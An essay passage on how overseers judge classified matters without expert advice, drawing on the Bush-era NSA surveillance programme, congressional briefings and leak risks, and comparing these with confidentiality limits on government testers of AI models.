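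The reversal that *The Telegraph* reported on 11 October meant that American developers could give the British early access without coming into conflict with the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic and the administration's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the story, according to *The Straits Times*.

Developers submit models to UK AISI voluntarily, so the reversal let the two companies share new ones but did not require them to. It isn't clear whether Anthropic later gave the institute Mythos 5.1.

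## What is lost when an overseer must judge alone?

An overseer who has to judge secret information alone can miss a mistake that a second expert would have caught. She may also be unable to prove later what officials told her or how she answered, and they may treat her silence as agreement. The best evidence for these losses comes from the President's Surveillance Program, because the inspectors general of five agencies later examined it with access to the secret papers. No comparable inquiry into AI testing seems to exist, so the losses there have to be inferred.

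### One lawyer's analysis

The White House decided which Justice Department lawyers could know about the programme, just as it did for members of Congress. The department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the President and the Attorney General on what the law allows. From October 2001 until he left in May 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer there with access, according to the *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program*. Jay Bybee, who headed the office for most of that time, learned of Yoo's work on the programme only later, from the media. The office normally has other lawyers review its opinions, but nobody else there could see Yoo's opinions on the programme.

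Yoo wrote his first opinion directly addressing the programme in early November 2001, about four weeks after it began. He argued that FISA could not restrict the President's power to order warrantless searches to protect national security. He also wrote that Congress had never clearly stated that it wanted to restrict that power, so lawyers should not read FISA as if it had.

When Yoo left, the White House chose another Justice Department official, Patrick Philbin, to advise on the programme. Philbin persuaded David Addington, Vice President Cheney's counsel, to give Jack Goldsmith access as well. Goldsmith took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003.

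The two men found serious gaps in Yoo's work. He had not mentioned a section of FISA that lets the government conduct surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war. If Congress allowed 15 days, it presumably expected the usual rules to apply for the rest of the war, which is hard to reconcile with Yoo's reading. He had also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), a leading case on what a president may do without Congress's approval, in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

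A lawyer who knew FISA and constitutional law could have noticed both omissions just by reading the opinion. A third problem was harder to find because it required comparing the legal papers with the operations themselves. Yoo's memoranda did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing, so they could not show that those activities were legal. Goldsmith could make the comparison, and he visited the NSA for briefings.

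Philbin, a lawyer, began taking his concerns to Attorney General John Ashcroft in August 2003, the month after Senator Rockefeller's letter to Cheney. Philbin and Rockefeller were uneasy about the same secret, but only Philbin could read the legal opinions and discuss them with a colleague.

Although Ashcroft was a lawyer and headed the Justice Department, his position was similar to Rockefeller's. He approved the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme and kept approving renewals about every 45 days. He asked the White House to admit his deputy and his chief of staff to the programme, without success. For more than two years he misunderstood part of what he was signing. In May 2004 he wrote that he had been certifying the programme under a misimpression of some of its activities until Philbin, and later Goldsmith, explained them to him.

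The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that it was "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on one lawyer for the first legal assessment. He thought the lack of review contributed to an analysis that was at least factually flawed. He could not establish how hard Ashcroft had pressed for more help, because Ashcroft, Yoo and Addington did not give him interviews.

### How much the second opinion changed

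In December 2003 Goldsmith and Philbin told the White House that the programme might not survive in its current form. James Comey, the new Deputy Attorney General, gained access to the programme early in 2004 and agreed with them. Ashcroft also agreed on 4 March, hours before he went into hospital with severe pancreatitis. Comey took over as acting Attorney General and refused to certify the next renewal unless the White House changed the programme. President Bush renewed it on 11 March with a certification from the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, instead. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, drafted letters of resignation or prepared to leave, and within a week Bush agreed to stop the activities that the department considered unlawful.

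According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, Goldsmith's office found three of the programme's four types of collection legally supportable, partly on a new theory that Congress had authorised them when it approved military force after the September 11 attacks. Only the bulk collection of internet metadata had to stop, and in July 2004 a FISA court order allowed the NSA to resume it. The agency regained essentially the same authority, although the court specified which data links it could use and limited how many people could see the data.

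Most of the programme survived expert review, which someone defending the original secrecy could cite as evidence that about two years of isolation did little harm. But the reviewers had to find new legal grounds for it, and Bush nearly lost the leaders of the Justice Department and the FBI in the process. In a classified volume later released in part, the department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) also found that the White House's strict control of access had given lawyers with the relevant expertise less chance to advise on whether the NSA could reach the same goals under FISA. The OIG thought the government should have moved the programme to the FISA court's supervision earlier, but conceded that this would have been very complex and would have required novel readings of the law that some judges might have rejected.

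Other evidence suggests that a second lawyer is not always enough. In October 2001 three of the NSA's own lawyers concluded that the authorisation was legal, the general counsel within a day. They did not write down their reasoning and had not seen Yoo's. When the general counsel asked to see Yoo's opinion, Addington refused but read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone. The agency's inspector general and deputy general counsel asked again in December 2003, and Addington refused them too. All three officials said they could do their jobs without it, but the inspector general found it "strange that NSA was told to execute a secret program" without learning the legal theory behind it.

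The NSA's lawyers worked for the agency that wanted to run the programme, had a day or a few days to decide, and could not read the argument they were in effect endorsing. Goldsmith had played no part in writing the opinions, and he had months to study them with a colleague. A committee lawyer advising Rockefeller would have been independent of the NSA, but Addington would probably have refused to show her the opinion too. She could still have told the senator that the refusal was a bad sign, and that the administration needed to explain FISA's section on wartime surveillance.

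The same secrecy produced more ordinary mistakes. Addington would not let most of the NSA's operations staff read the President's authorisation, and the agency's inspector general called this a primary cause of two early violations of the authorisation's terms. In February 2003 the inspector general learned that the NSA had not reported some violations to the usual overseers because none of them had clearance to read the report.

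Prosecutors had a similar problem, because the law requires them to give defendants certain evidence in the government's possession, and the programme might have produced some. In 2003 the Justice Department assigned this issue to Yoo. None of the department's lawyers who handled terrorism prosecutions had access to the programme until mid-2004, so the department lacked advice from the people who understood the issue best. The inspector general later recommended that the department consider whether it had to re-examine old cases.

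### The briefing of 10 March 2004

The programme's authorisation was due to expire on 11 March 2004. The afternoon before, Cheney, Gonzales, Hayden and other officials met the eight congressional leaders in the White House Situation Room. They invited nobody from the Justice Department, so the leaders heard about Comey's objections only from people who disagreed with him. The next day, Mueller told Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, that this had contributed to a strong impression of an "end run" around Comey.

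Gonzales told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2007 that there had been a "consensus in the room" for continuing the activities, "at least for now", despite Comey's objections. Rockefeller, Pelosi and Daschle disputed this, according to The New York Sun's *Documents Show Briefing Focused on Surveillance Program*. Talking Points Memo's *Pelosi* quoted Pelosi's spokesman as saying she had "made clear her disagreement with the program continuing despite Comey's objection". Rockefeller said Gonzales might have committed perjury.

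Gonzales had some support. One of the eight, speaking anonymously in The New York Times' *Gonzales Denies Improper Pressure on Ashcroft* (2007), confirmed that the group had reached a consensus and had thought emergency legislation would risk revealing secrets. Pelosi did not dispute that most of those present had favoured continuing. But the journalist Barton Gellman said in 2008 that he had spoken to four people who were at the meeting, not all of them Democrats, and that all four rejected the White House's version. emptywheel's *Is Cheney Relying on Gonzales' Retroactive Notes?* (2008) reproduces his remarks.

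Some of this disagreement may be about the word "consensus". If five or six leaders said yes and two or three said no, Gonzales could have called it a consensus and Pelosi could truthfully have said that she had objected. Cheney's account can't be reconciled with an objection, because he said in December 2008 that the leaders were "unanimous, Republican and Democrat alike", and that when he asked whether he should seek legislation they answered "Absolutely not". He also remembered nine leaders. The ninth, House majority leader Tom DeLay, had a separate briefing the following day, according to records from the office of the Director of National Intelligence.

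The White House's next steps cast more doubt on Cheney's account. On 11 March Card told Mueller that the programme would end if nobody could find a "legislative fix" by 6 May. On 12 March Bush told Comey that he would shut the programme down if Congress had not changed FISA by then. If all the leaders had just told Cheney not to ask Congress for a new law, it is odd that the President and his chief of staff were still counting on one. They may have hoped to change the leaders' minds, or the leaders may have been less definite than Cheney remembered.

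The participants disagreed about which programme they had discussed. Gonzales testified that Comey's dispute concerned "other intelligence activities", not the Terrorist Surveillance Program, the administration's name for the interception of al-Qaeda's international calls and emails. But a 2006 memo from the Director of National Intelligence listed the meeting as a briefing on the Terrorist Surveillance Program, according to CBS News' *Documents Contradict Gonzales Testimony*. Harman insisted there was only one programme, with different parts.

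The inspectors general largely sided with Harman. Bush had authorised all the activities in a single document, and they found Gonzales's testimony confusing and inaccurate, though not intentionally misleading. The confusion matters because a leader who said "keep going" may have been agreeing to the interception of al-Qaeda's telephone calls, which Comey was not trying to stop, rather than the bulk collection of Americans' internet records.

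### Gonzales's notes

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Regarding Allegations of Mishandling of Classified Documents* (2008) describes Gonzales's written account of the meeting. He said Bush had told him to write it. He wrote it in a spiral notebook within a few days of the meeting, probably the following weekend, and finished in one sitting except for a line he added within the next day. He said he wanted to record how the leaders had reacted.

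Emptywheel suspects that Gonzales wrote the notes to protect the White House. By that weekend Comey and Mueller had both told Bush of their objections in person, and the administration had good reason to want proof that Congress had approved. The timing fits that suspicion, but Gonzales was unsure which day he wrote the notes, and it isn't known when Bush told him to write them. Given the events of that week, an honest official might also have waited until the weekend.

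The notes do not entirely favour Gonzales. According to the inspectors general, they record that individual leaders expressed "thoughts and concerns". Gonzales separately told investigators that the consensus was to continue. The inspectors general wrote that his testimony essentially matched the notes, so the notes probably record both the concerns and the consensus. NSA officials who reviewed the notes in 2007 judged that only four of the 21 paragraphs contained classified information. The leaders' reactions may well be in the other 17, but the notes do not appear to be public.

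Gonzales's notes, even if honest, would be a poor substitute for a shared record, because he worked for the President, who wanted the programme to continue, and the leaders had no chance to correct what he wrote. He took the notes with him when he became Attorney General and at some point had them at his home, in breach of the security rules. He consulted them again in 2007 to prepare his testimony. Daschle, who said that officials had forbidden him to take notes at his briefings, had to answer from memory.

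No official inquiry has established what happened at the meeting. The Justice Department's inspector general did not try to interview the congressional leaders about it, because he considered the question outside the scope of his review. But he could reconstruct what happened at Ashcroft's bedside that same evening almost minute by minute, because several people with different loyalties had kept records that investigators could compare. Ashcroft's FBI guards noted that Gonzales and Card entered the room at 7.35 p.m. and left at 7.40. Goldsmith took notes, and Mueller, who arrived moments later, wrote down that Ashcroft was "feeble, barely articulate, clearly stressed".

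### The CIA's list of briefings

A similar dispute arose over the CIA's "enhanced interrogation techniques", harsh methods it used on suspected terrorists, including waterboarding, which simulates drowning. In 2009 the agency sent Congress a list of 40 briefings that officials had given members on these techniques since 2002. Pelosi, by then Speaker of the House, accused the agency of misleading her about waterboarding at a briefing in 2002.

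The list was a weak basis for settling the argument. It omitted that Cheney had personally overseen at least four of the briefings in 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney held briefings on interrogation*. For those meetings, the CIA wrote "not available" where it should have recorded who was in charge. A senior intelligence official told the newspaper that the agency always concealed the names of individual briefers and in some cases had never recorded them.

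Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2002, had for years recorded his daily activities in notebooks. When the CIA told him that it had briefed him on four dates in 2002, he checked the notebooks and found no briefing on three of those dates. He said in May 2009 that the agency had accepted the correction.

The CIA's mistakes may have been clerical. But without his notebooks, Graham would have had only his memory of events seven years earlier to dispute an official list, and most people would have believed the list. The notebooks were less useful for the one briefing that did take place. They could confirm the date, but he had to rely on memory when he said he did not recall hearing about waterboarding.

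A missing record can also hide why an overseer changed position, as one of Cheney's briefings shows. In early 2005 Rockefeller and Harman were calling for a full investigation of the interrogations, and Roberts had suggested that he might support one. On 8 March Cheney met the three of them and the chairman of the House committee. Roberts came out against a separate investigation at about that time, and the proposal soon failed. Cheney may have persuaded him with new facts or an appeal to loyalty, or the meeting may not have influenced him. Without an account of it, voters and other senators had no way to judge whether Roberts had a good reason.

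### When officials count silence as agreement

Administration officials used the March 2004 briefing almost immediately. Gonzales later said that he had gone to Ashcroft's bedside that evening with the Gang of Eight's backing, according to The Washington Times (2007). The next day Addington asked Hayden whether the NSA would continue the program without the Attorney General's signature, and Hayden agreed. He gave the agency's inspector general three reasons: the members of Congress he had briefed the day before were "supportive of continuing the Program", he knew its value, and the NSA's lawyers considered it legal.

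In the inspector general's draft, the word "supportive" is part of Hayden's explanation of his own decision, although people sometimes cite it as the inspector general's finding. The draft contains no sign that anyone checked the explanation with the members. It is still important evidence, because it shows that the members' apparent attitude influenced what the NSA did when the Justice Department was refusing to approve the programme.

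By then the people involved were relying on each other's assurances. Hayden said he had taken Ashcroft's signature in 2001 as assurance that the programme was lawful. Ashcroft had relied on Yoo and had misunderstood some of the activities. Harman had only officials' assurances about the Justice Department's reviews. When the department withdrew its approval, Hayden pointed to the support of Harman and the other leaders. Each person could reasonably think that somebody else had examined the programme's legality properly, but Philbin and Goldsmith were the first people outside the White House and the NSA to do so with all the relevant papers.

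No law required the Attorney General to certify the authorisations, but Gonzales told the inspectors general that certification would have value for "purely political considerations" if Congress or an inspector general later investigated. A list of members of Congress who were briefed is useful in the same way, as Bush's 2005 radio address showed.

The presiding judge of the FISA court also had restricted access to the programme. In 2002 Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, the new presiding judge, was allowed to read a short legal memorandum by Yoo but not to keep it for study. The NSA's inspector general noted in a draft report that the government never brought the programme before the court as a case, and concluded that the court therefore expressed no view on whether it was legal. That seems right, and the same reasoning applies to the members of Congress, who weren't asked for a formal decision either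 and had even less to read.

Silence sometimes means agreement. The eight leaders were experienced politicians who knew how to object, and several probably wanted the programme to continue. The administration's account may be fair to those members, but it counts the others as agreeing too. Pelosi's spokesman said that she did object, yet Gonzales described a "consensus" and Cheney used the word "unanimous". Rockefeller had written eight months earlier that he could not endorse what he was unable to evaluate. Reyes later complained about having neither counsel nor experts, which suggests that other leaders could have written much the same.

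Comey's refusal was harder to overlook because the White House wanted his signature. Mueller could withdraw the FBI from the programme, and he told Bush that a presidential order alone could not assure him that the FBI's work was legal. Both men also had lawyers to tell them that their doubts were sound. A congressional leader with a vague worry, no adviser and nothing to sign is much more likely to give a polite reply that officials can later remember as support.

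AI testers may face a milder version of this. They keep written records, so a developer would find it hard to dispute what they tested. But a developer can truthfully announce that a government institute tested its model, and many readers will assume the model passed. If the institute isn't allowed to publish its findings, it can't easily explain that its staff couldn't judge some of the model's answers.

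### What an AI tester might miss

No published study seems to have compared government testers who could consult outside specialists with those who could not, but the review of the surveillance programme suggests where a tester working alone could go wrong.

A lawyer who knew FISA could spot the section that Yoo had left out, and a biologist might notice that a model's protocol skips a necessary step. Without that help, a tester could delay a harmless product by flagging a method that would fail in the laboratory, or let a dangerous one go on sale by passing a method that would work.

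Expertise without full access may not be enough. Goldsmith and Philbin could compare Yoo's memoranda with what the NSA was doing, which is how they discovered that the memoranda misdescribed the programme. A specialist who reads only a tester's cleaned-up summary of a model's answer can't make that kind of comparison. If the tester leaves out a detail because she does not recognise its importance, the specialist may confidently give a different opinion from the one the full answer would have led to.

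Even a specialist who reads everything may be unable to settle the matter. Goldsmith could check Yoo's opinion against the text of FISA, but a biologist who reads a protocol may have only an opinion about whether it would work, and a second biologist may disagree.

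## Do the reasons for the restrictions hold up?

An overseer who judges alone may make mistakes, but a leak can be worse because nobody can take it back. In June 1943 Andrew May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, told reporters that American submarines were surviving in the Pacific because the Japanese set their depth charges too shallow. Charles Lockwood, the admiral who commanded the submarines, believed the Japanese then corrected the error, and he blamed May for the loss of as many as ten boats and 800 men. His estimate is hard to check, but officials fear this kind of harm.

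Each extra person who knows a secret might sell it or let it slip, and the harm may fall on soldiers or agents who had no say in who heard it. Leon Panetta planned to tell only the committees' leaders when lives were at stake. He wrote that disclosure could be "inadvertent or otherwise", according to the Congressional Research Service. A loyal lawyer could reveal a secret by asking a librarian for an unusual file.

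This argument is strongest for something like a hostage rescue. Few people know about it, a leak could get the hostages or their rescuers killed, and secrecy is needed only until the operation ends. A senator can also form a reasonable view of whether to attempt a rescue without asking a lawyer or an engineer.

The case for restricting briefings is weaker for a surveillance programme that runs for years. The Bush administration said that the law let it brief only some committee members where wider briefings "would pose an unacceptable risk to the national security". Kitrosser (2008), in *Congressional Oversight of National Security Activities*, finds the administration's account of the danger vague. Officials accepted that terrorists already knew the United States could intercept their calls, but said that news of the programme would remind them and might suggest that the surveillance was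 broader than they had assumed. The second point has some force, since the NSA was collecting more than most people knew. That is a reason to keep the programme secret from al-Qaeda, but it justifies excluding a committee lawyer only if telling her makes a leak appreciably more likely.

Officials have also promised to restrict briefings only rarely. James Clapper, nominated as Director of National Intelligence in 2010, told the Senate that he had to inform the committees of extremely sensitive matters, but that the law gave him some latitude in how he did so. He wrote that limited initial notifications should happen "only in the most exceptional circumstances". Panetta used a similar test, which was whether lives were at risk.

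Neither promise binds a successor, and earlier practice was looser. The surveillance programme stayed restricted for more than four years, and Block (2020) notes in *Turf Wars* that the White House also told only four congressional leaders about the CIA's interrogation programme. No public count of these briefings seems to exist, so it's hard to know whether Clapper and Panetta did better. Erwin could not establish whether presidents had generally limited Gang of Eight notices to the highly sensitive operations Congress had in mind.

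### Who leaks?

Official figures don't show whether Congress leaks more than the executive branch. Agencies refer suspected leaks to the Justice Department every year, but the Federation of American Scientists (2019) notes that the published totals don't separate agencies from congressional committees. The remaining evidence consists of opinions, accusations and a few known cases.

Intelligence officials' opinions are the most useful here because they have little reason to flatter Congress. L. Britt Snider interviewed many of them for the CIA's *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers* (1997), and most acknowledged that Congress had a good record of protecting classified information. Snider had worked for the Senate Intelligence Committee, so he may have been receptive to this view. The officials still worried about losing control of a secret once they had shared it, and one said this made analysts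 "more guarded" in Congress.

Some of Snider's examples support their caution. In 1987 CIA analysts repeatedly briefed a small group of congressmen who wanted sanctions against Toshiba for helping the Soviet Union build quieter submarines, and the most damning information reached the press. Another analyst told a member with no background in national security that her briefing was classified. The member replied, "Well, I'm declassifying it." Congressional staff protected the secret by talking her out of it.

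Each branch has blamed the other for decades. In the 1980s William Casey, Reagan's CIA director, accused the Senate Intelligence Committee of compromising secrets. Its vice chairman, Patrick Leahy, replied that the leaks came from the administration (Los Angeles Times, *Administration Is Accused of CIA Leaks*). *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches* (Engelberg, 1986) reported that the committee's Republican chairman, David Durenberger, also held executive officials largely responsible. In October 1986 a committee report found that authorised disclosures and leaks by the administration were "so commonplace as to imperil many sensitive programs and operations" (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

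Durenberger and Leahy were not neutral, though Durenberger, as a Republican chairman, had less reason than Leahy to embarrass a Republican president. Leahy later admitted letting a reporter read a draft of the committee's unclassified report on the Iran-Contra affair, which the committee had voted not to release.

Even a single leak can be hard to trace. After *The Washington Post* reported that Reagan had authorised covert action against Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama, a White House aide said this proved "you can't tell Congress anything without it leaking". The leaders of the Senate committee answered that reporters had asked them about the operation before officials briefed the committee. According to *Time*, the *Post*'s editors said they had sources in both Congress and the executive branch.

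Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, argues that the executive branch tolerates many of its own leaks because senior officials benefit from them. An official can test a policy or answer a critic by speaking anonymously to a reporter, and strict enforcement would make that harder. He counts roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act. This tolerance gives reason to doubt official alarm about one more adviser. But Pozen studied the executive branch, so his work doesn't show that Congress leaks less.

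The executive branch would probably leak more than Congress even if its staff were just as discreet, because many more of them know secrets. A press article from the 1980s, *US Leak-Plugging Effort Turns Inward*, put the number of people cleared for highly sensitive intelligence at between 125,000 and 185,000. A fair comparison would need the number of leaks per person with access, which nobody seems to have calculated.

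At least one source for the *New York Times* story on the surveillance programme worked in the executive branch. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, called one of the paper's reporters in 2004. He suspected that the programme was illegal and had asked his supervisors about it, according to The Intercept's *Almost 12 Years After Calling a Reporter* (2016). The District of Columbia Court of Appeals later censured him, and the ABA Journal's *Former Justice Department lawyer is censured for telling journalist about wiretap program* lists his wish to promote compliance with the law among the mitigating factors.

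The reporters eventually had nearly a dozen sources, according to the Ridenhour Prizes' *Truth-Telling Prize Recipient, 2009*, and some of them could have worked in Congress. Still, keeping lawyers away from the programme did not keep it secret. It may have encouraged the leak, because a lawyer who can't get an answer about a programme's legality inside the government has more reason to look for one outside.

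Congressional staff have also broken the rules. In 2018 James Wolfe, for many years the Senate Intelligence Committee's director of security, pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. Prosecutors did not charge him with leaking classified information, but his case shows that a clearance and a long career don't guarantee discretion. In 2020 John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, complained that members of Congress had talked to the media about briefings (The Washington Times (2020)). This evidence shows that Congress can leak, but it doesn't suggest that cleared congressional staff are a greater danger than the officials who already know the secrets.

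### How much risk does one more lawyer add?

A few committee lawyers would have slightly raised the risk of a leak, even though more than 500 people already had clearance for the surveillance programme. If each person independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among 500 people is about 39.4%. Adding a lawyer for each of the four committee leaders raises it to about 39.6%. If only 20 people know the secret, the same four lawyers raise the chance from about 2.0% to 2.4%. Each lawyer adds about a tenth of a percentage point in the small group and somewhat less in the large one.

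The risk is therefore small but real in both cases. The 500 clearances matter more as evidence that officials were willing to accept such a risk to get analysts, engineers and managers for the programme. To refuse a committee lawyer, they would have to think that she was unusually likely to leak or that her advice was worth less than the work of the last analyst they admitted.

When Congress revised the Gang of Eight procedure in 1991, the negotiators expected the executive branch to restrict knowledge of such operations among its own officials too. The expectation concerned covert action, so it did not formally apply to the NSA's programme, but it is a sensible test of whether officials sincerely believe in the need for secrecy. If they consider a secret too dangerous to share with one cleared lawyer in Congress, they should be able to show that they have been almost as strict with themselves.

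Agencies haven't always been so strict with congressional staff either. Snider found that agencies with very sensitive information sometimes gave it to the committees' staff directors in place of the chairman and ranking member. Erwin notes that staff directors sometimes attend Gang of Four briefings. The agencies evidently didn't consider every aide an unacceptable risk.

In *Testimony of Heidi Kitrosser*, Kitrosser (2008) told a Senate subcommittee that excluding staff on security grounds seemed no more reasonable than excluding members. Staff work under the same physical security and must pass background checks that members do not face. She accepted that insisting on including staff could make officials less willing to share information, whether their worry about security was genuine or a pretext.

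Congress has since kept its checks on staff and tightened some of them. Senators take no secrecy oath, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), Senate staff who see classified information must hold a clearance, sign a nondisclosure agreement and attend security briefings every year. They can lose their clearance or their job for a careless breach, and the Senate's security office can refer a deliberate one to the Justice Department.

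The rules also limit who can get a clearance. A senator may normally have only two cleared personal aides, and a House member's personal staff can't get access to the most tightly controlled intelligence. These limits are sensible precautions against a careless or disloyal adviser, but they don't justify denying a committee leader any adviser, since the committee already employs people who have passed the security checks.

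### Can briefed leaders object without advice?

Supporters of restricted briefings answer that members have other remedies, such as complaining to the President or congressional leaders, or trying to withhold money. Peter Hoekstra, a Republican who had chaired the House Intelligence Committee under Bush, criticized colleagues who said they were powerless. "This is nuts, this saying, 'I couldn't do anything,'" he told *The Hill* in 2009, as Erwin records. He said that at least once he had complained to Bush and got a policy changed.

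Hoekstra did not identify the policy in the remarks Erwin cites, so it is hard to say how much his example proves. He belonged to the President's party and chaired a committee the White House needed. Rockefeller, a Democrat in the minority, wrote to Cheney and got no reply.

But Democrats could sometimes succeed too. According to press reports in 2004, the administration planned to have the CIA help favoured candidates in Iraq's coming election. Pelosi complained angrily to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, and the administration reportedly scaled the plan back. Erwin cites some observers who say any administration would have to think carefully before starting a covert action that the briefed leaders opposed.

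Pelosi could object effectively without expert advice because she could see for herself that secretly influencing an election was a bad idea. The surveillance programme raised a legal question that a non-lawyer could easily miss. Harman later wrote that officials had not told her that the administration was violating FISA, "nor did it occur to me". She was free to complain to the President, but she hadn't noticed the problem. Block adds that the leaders have no time to work through large amounts of material themselves.

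Withholding money is harder than complaining, because the leaders would need votes from colleagues who don't know about the programme. A respected chair might get a small cut added to the classified part of the budget by asking colleagues to trust her. This would be harder if the agency objected, since it could defend the money in general terms while she could not describe the programme she wanted to stop.

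Even the two senators responsible for defence spending who knew about the surveillance programme would have needed votes. They would first have had to decide whether the programme was illegal or ineffective, and a lawyer or an engineer could have helped them do that.

### Do the reasons for AI confidentiality hold up?

AI developers have commercial secrets to protect as well as dangerous ones. NIST cited "commercial sensitivities" when it declined to publish its first testing agreements. A rival that learned what an unreleased model could do might copy the approach or bring forward its own launch. Outside specialists add to this risk if they also work for rivals, and several developers would want to hire the few biologists who know AI well. A company could reasonably object to such a specialist, as it might object to Scale AI because of Meta's stake. That is a reason to ask about a specialist's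 other clients and choose someone else if necessary.

Theft is a more serious worry, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. In early 2023 Meta vetted researchers who applied for the weights of its LLaMA model, but someone posted the weights online within about a week of their release. Company employees can be a danger too. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI trade secrets.

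These cases are good reasons not to send weights to an outside biologist. But a biologist who reads one of the model's answers on a secure computer doesn't get the weights, so he can't run the model or remove its safeguards. Giving him a login would be riskier, because he could collect many answers, which a rival could use to train its own model.

Some answers are dangerous in themselves. If a model has written a workable method for making a virus more deadly, each additional reader could misuse it or pass it on. A specialist probably adds less danger than most readers, since he may already know how to do the work. But even an expert may not have known about an unrepaired software flaw, and he could sell it at once. The tester still has good reason to tell the software's maker, because it can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about.

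AI developers themselves consult outsiders about dangerous material. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it had more than 50 outside experts test the model, some of them for biological and cybersecurity risks. Anthropic said that year that it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts probing its models. The companies chose these people and presumably bound them to secrecy. If they can do this safely, the danger of the material isn't enough reason to stop a government tester from consulting a similar expert under similar terms.

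No public report seems to describe a government tester at CAISI or UK AISI leaking a developer's secrets. That is encouraging, but the institutes are only a few years old and employ few people, and a company might keep quiet about a leak. Their record is even weaker evidence about outside specialists, because the public doesn't know whether the institutes have shown them any confidential answers.

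The main practical reason to accept companies' terms is probably that the companies might otherwise withdraw. A tester who insists on consulting a professor may lose access to the model, and then neither of them can examine it. In September 2026 British testers did lose access to new American models, but the reported cause was a White House request, not a leak or a dispute over advisers. Developers also have something to lose if they withdraw, because they want governments' goodwill and a government test helps reassure customers.

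A government may still decide that testing with a consultation ban is better than no testing, but that would be a judgement about its bargaining position and would not show that the ban makes anyone safer. The security and commercial reasons justify checking a specialist's employer, limiting which pages the specialist reads and imposing liability for a leak. The NIST consortium template goes further by letting a company refuse, without giving a reason, a specialist who passes every check.

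## How can an overseer get advice without spreading the secret?

Legislators, judges and AI companies have all let outsiders see secret material under certain conditions. How much the outsiders could contribute has depended on who chose them, who could reject them and which documents they could read.

### The Senate committee in 2006

The *New York Times* exposed the surveillance programme in December 2005. Al-Qaeda then knew about it, but most members of the intelligence committees still had no briefing. Democrats on the House committee hoped for one on 18 December, the day after Bush confirmed the programme. According to a statement Harman issued in February 2006, Hayden was prepared to brief the full committee, but Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, turned the request down. Hayden had run the programme for more than three years and knew the operational risks much better than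 Card.

The Senate committee made more progress. In March 2006 it and the administration agreed to create a subcommittee of seven to oversee the programme. The White House had to accept the number of members, but the senators chose them. Roberts appointed three fellow Republicans, Orrin Hatch, Mike DeWine and Kit Bond, according to his statement quoted in beSpacific's *Intelligence Committee Votes to Enhance Oversight of Terrorist Surveillance Program*. Rockefeller chose Dianne Feinstein and Carl Levin. The subcommittee's first White House briefing lasted more than two hours, and its members planned to visit the NSA's headquarters the following Monday, according to OODA Loop.

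In May the administration admitted the other eight members of the committee to the briefings. *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service* (Adler, Ekberg and colleagues, 2014) records that it also admitted three staff members, but not the minority's counsel. It isn't clear who chose the three. Almost three years after his letter to Cheney, Rockefeller could discuss the programme with all his colleagues on the committee, but still not with his own side's lawyer.

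The larger group also had few documents to consult. In February Rockefeller had asked for the presidential orders behind the programme and the legal opinions on it, but by 13 September he had received only a forwarded fax of talking points that the administration had approved. More senators could now ask whether the programme was legal, but they could not check the answers against Yoo's reasoning.

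The administration released the documents once it needed a law from Congress. In April 2007 it proposed protecting telephone and email companies from lawsuits over their help with the programme. Rockefeller, who had become chairman that January, replied that the committee first had to know whether everyone involved had relied on sound legal advice. On 9 October the administration gave the committee access to the presidential authorisations and the Justice Department's opinions. Nine days later the committee met to work on its bill, which it approved by 13 votes to 2.

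The final law, the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, protected the companies. It also tightened FISA's rule against government surveillance outside the Act and ordered the inspectors general to review the whole programme. Most of what the public knows about Yoo's mistakes comes from that review. The committee's experience suggests that admitting more people achieves little if they can't see the papers. The process also took almost two years and depended on an administration that wanted a new law.

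It's hard to tell whether the wider access caused any leaks. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls. Seven senators had been briefed by then, but so had hundreds of officials, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

### Advisers to the surveillance court

Until 2015 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually heard only from the government. Its judges had legal staff, but nobody whose job was to argue against an application. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required the presiding judges of the court and its appeals court to name at least five people who could serve as *amici curiae*, or friends of the court. These advisers may be experts in privacy, intelligence collection or communications technology, and they must be eligible for a security clearance.

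A judge must appoint one of them when the court considers that an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless the court finds an appointment inappropriate. In any other case, a judge may bring in someone with technical expertise. The government therefore can't choose the adviser, but it can keep someone out by refusing a clearance.

The adviser can read the application, relevant precedents and any other material that the court considers relevant to her work. The Act doesn't oblige the government to give her privileged information. If the court agrees, she may consult the other people on the list. The judges have already vetted them and all are eligible for clearances, so she can get a second opinion without going outside that group. Section 503 doesn't give a briefed member of Congress a similar option.

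The advisers have lost some arguments and won others. In 2015 the court appointed Amy Jeffress, a former federal prosecutor, in a case about communications that the government had collected by targeting foreigners abroad. The FBI was searching this material for information about Americans. Jeffress argued that the FBI's rules did too little to protect those Americans, but the judge disagreed. In 2018 she was one of the advisers when the court reviewed the rules again. Judge James Boasberg accepted several of the advisers' criticisms, including that the FBI had to record which search terms concerned Americans. The appeals court upheld him on that point in 2019, and the FBI changed its procedures.

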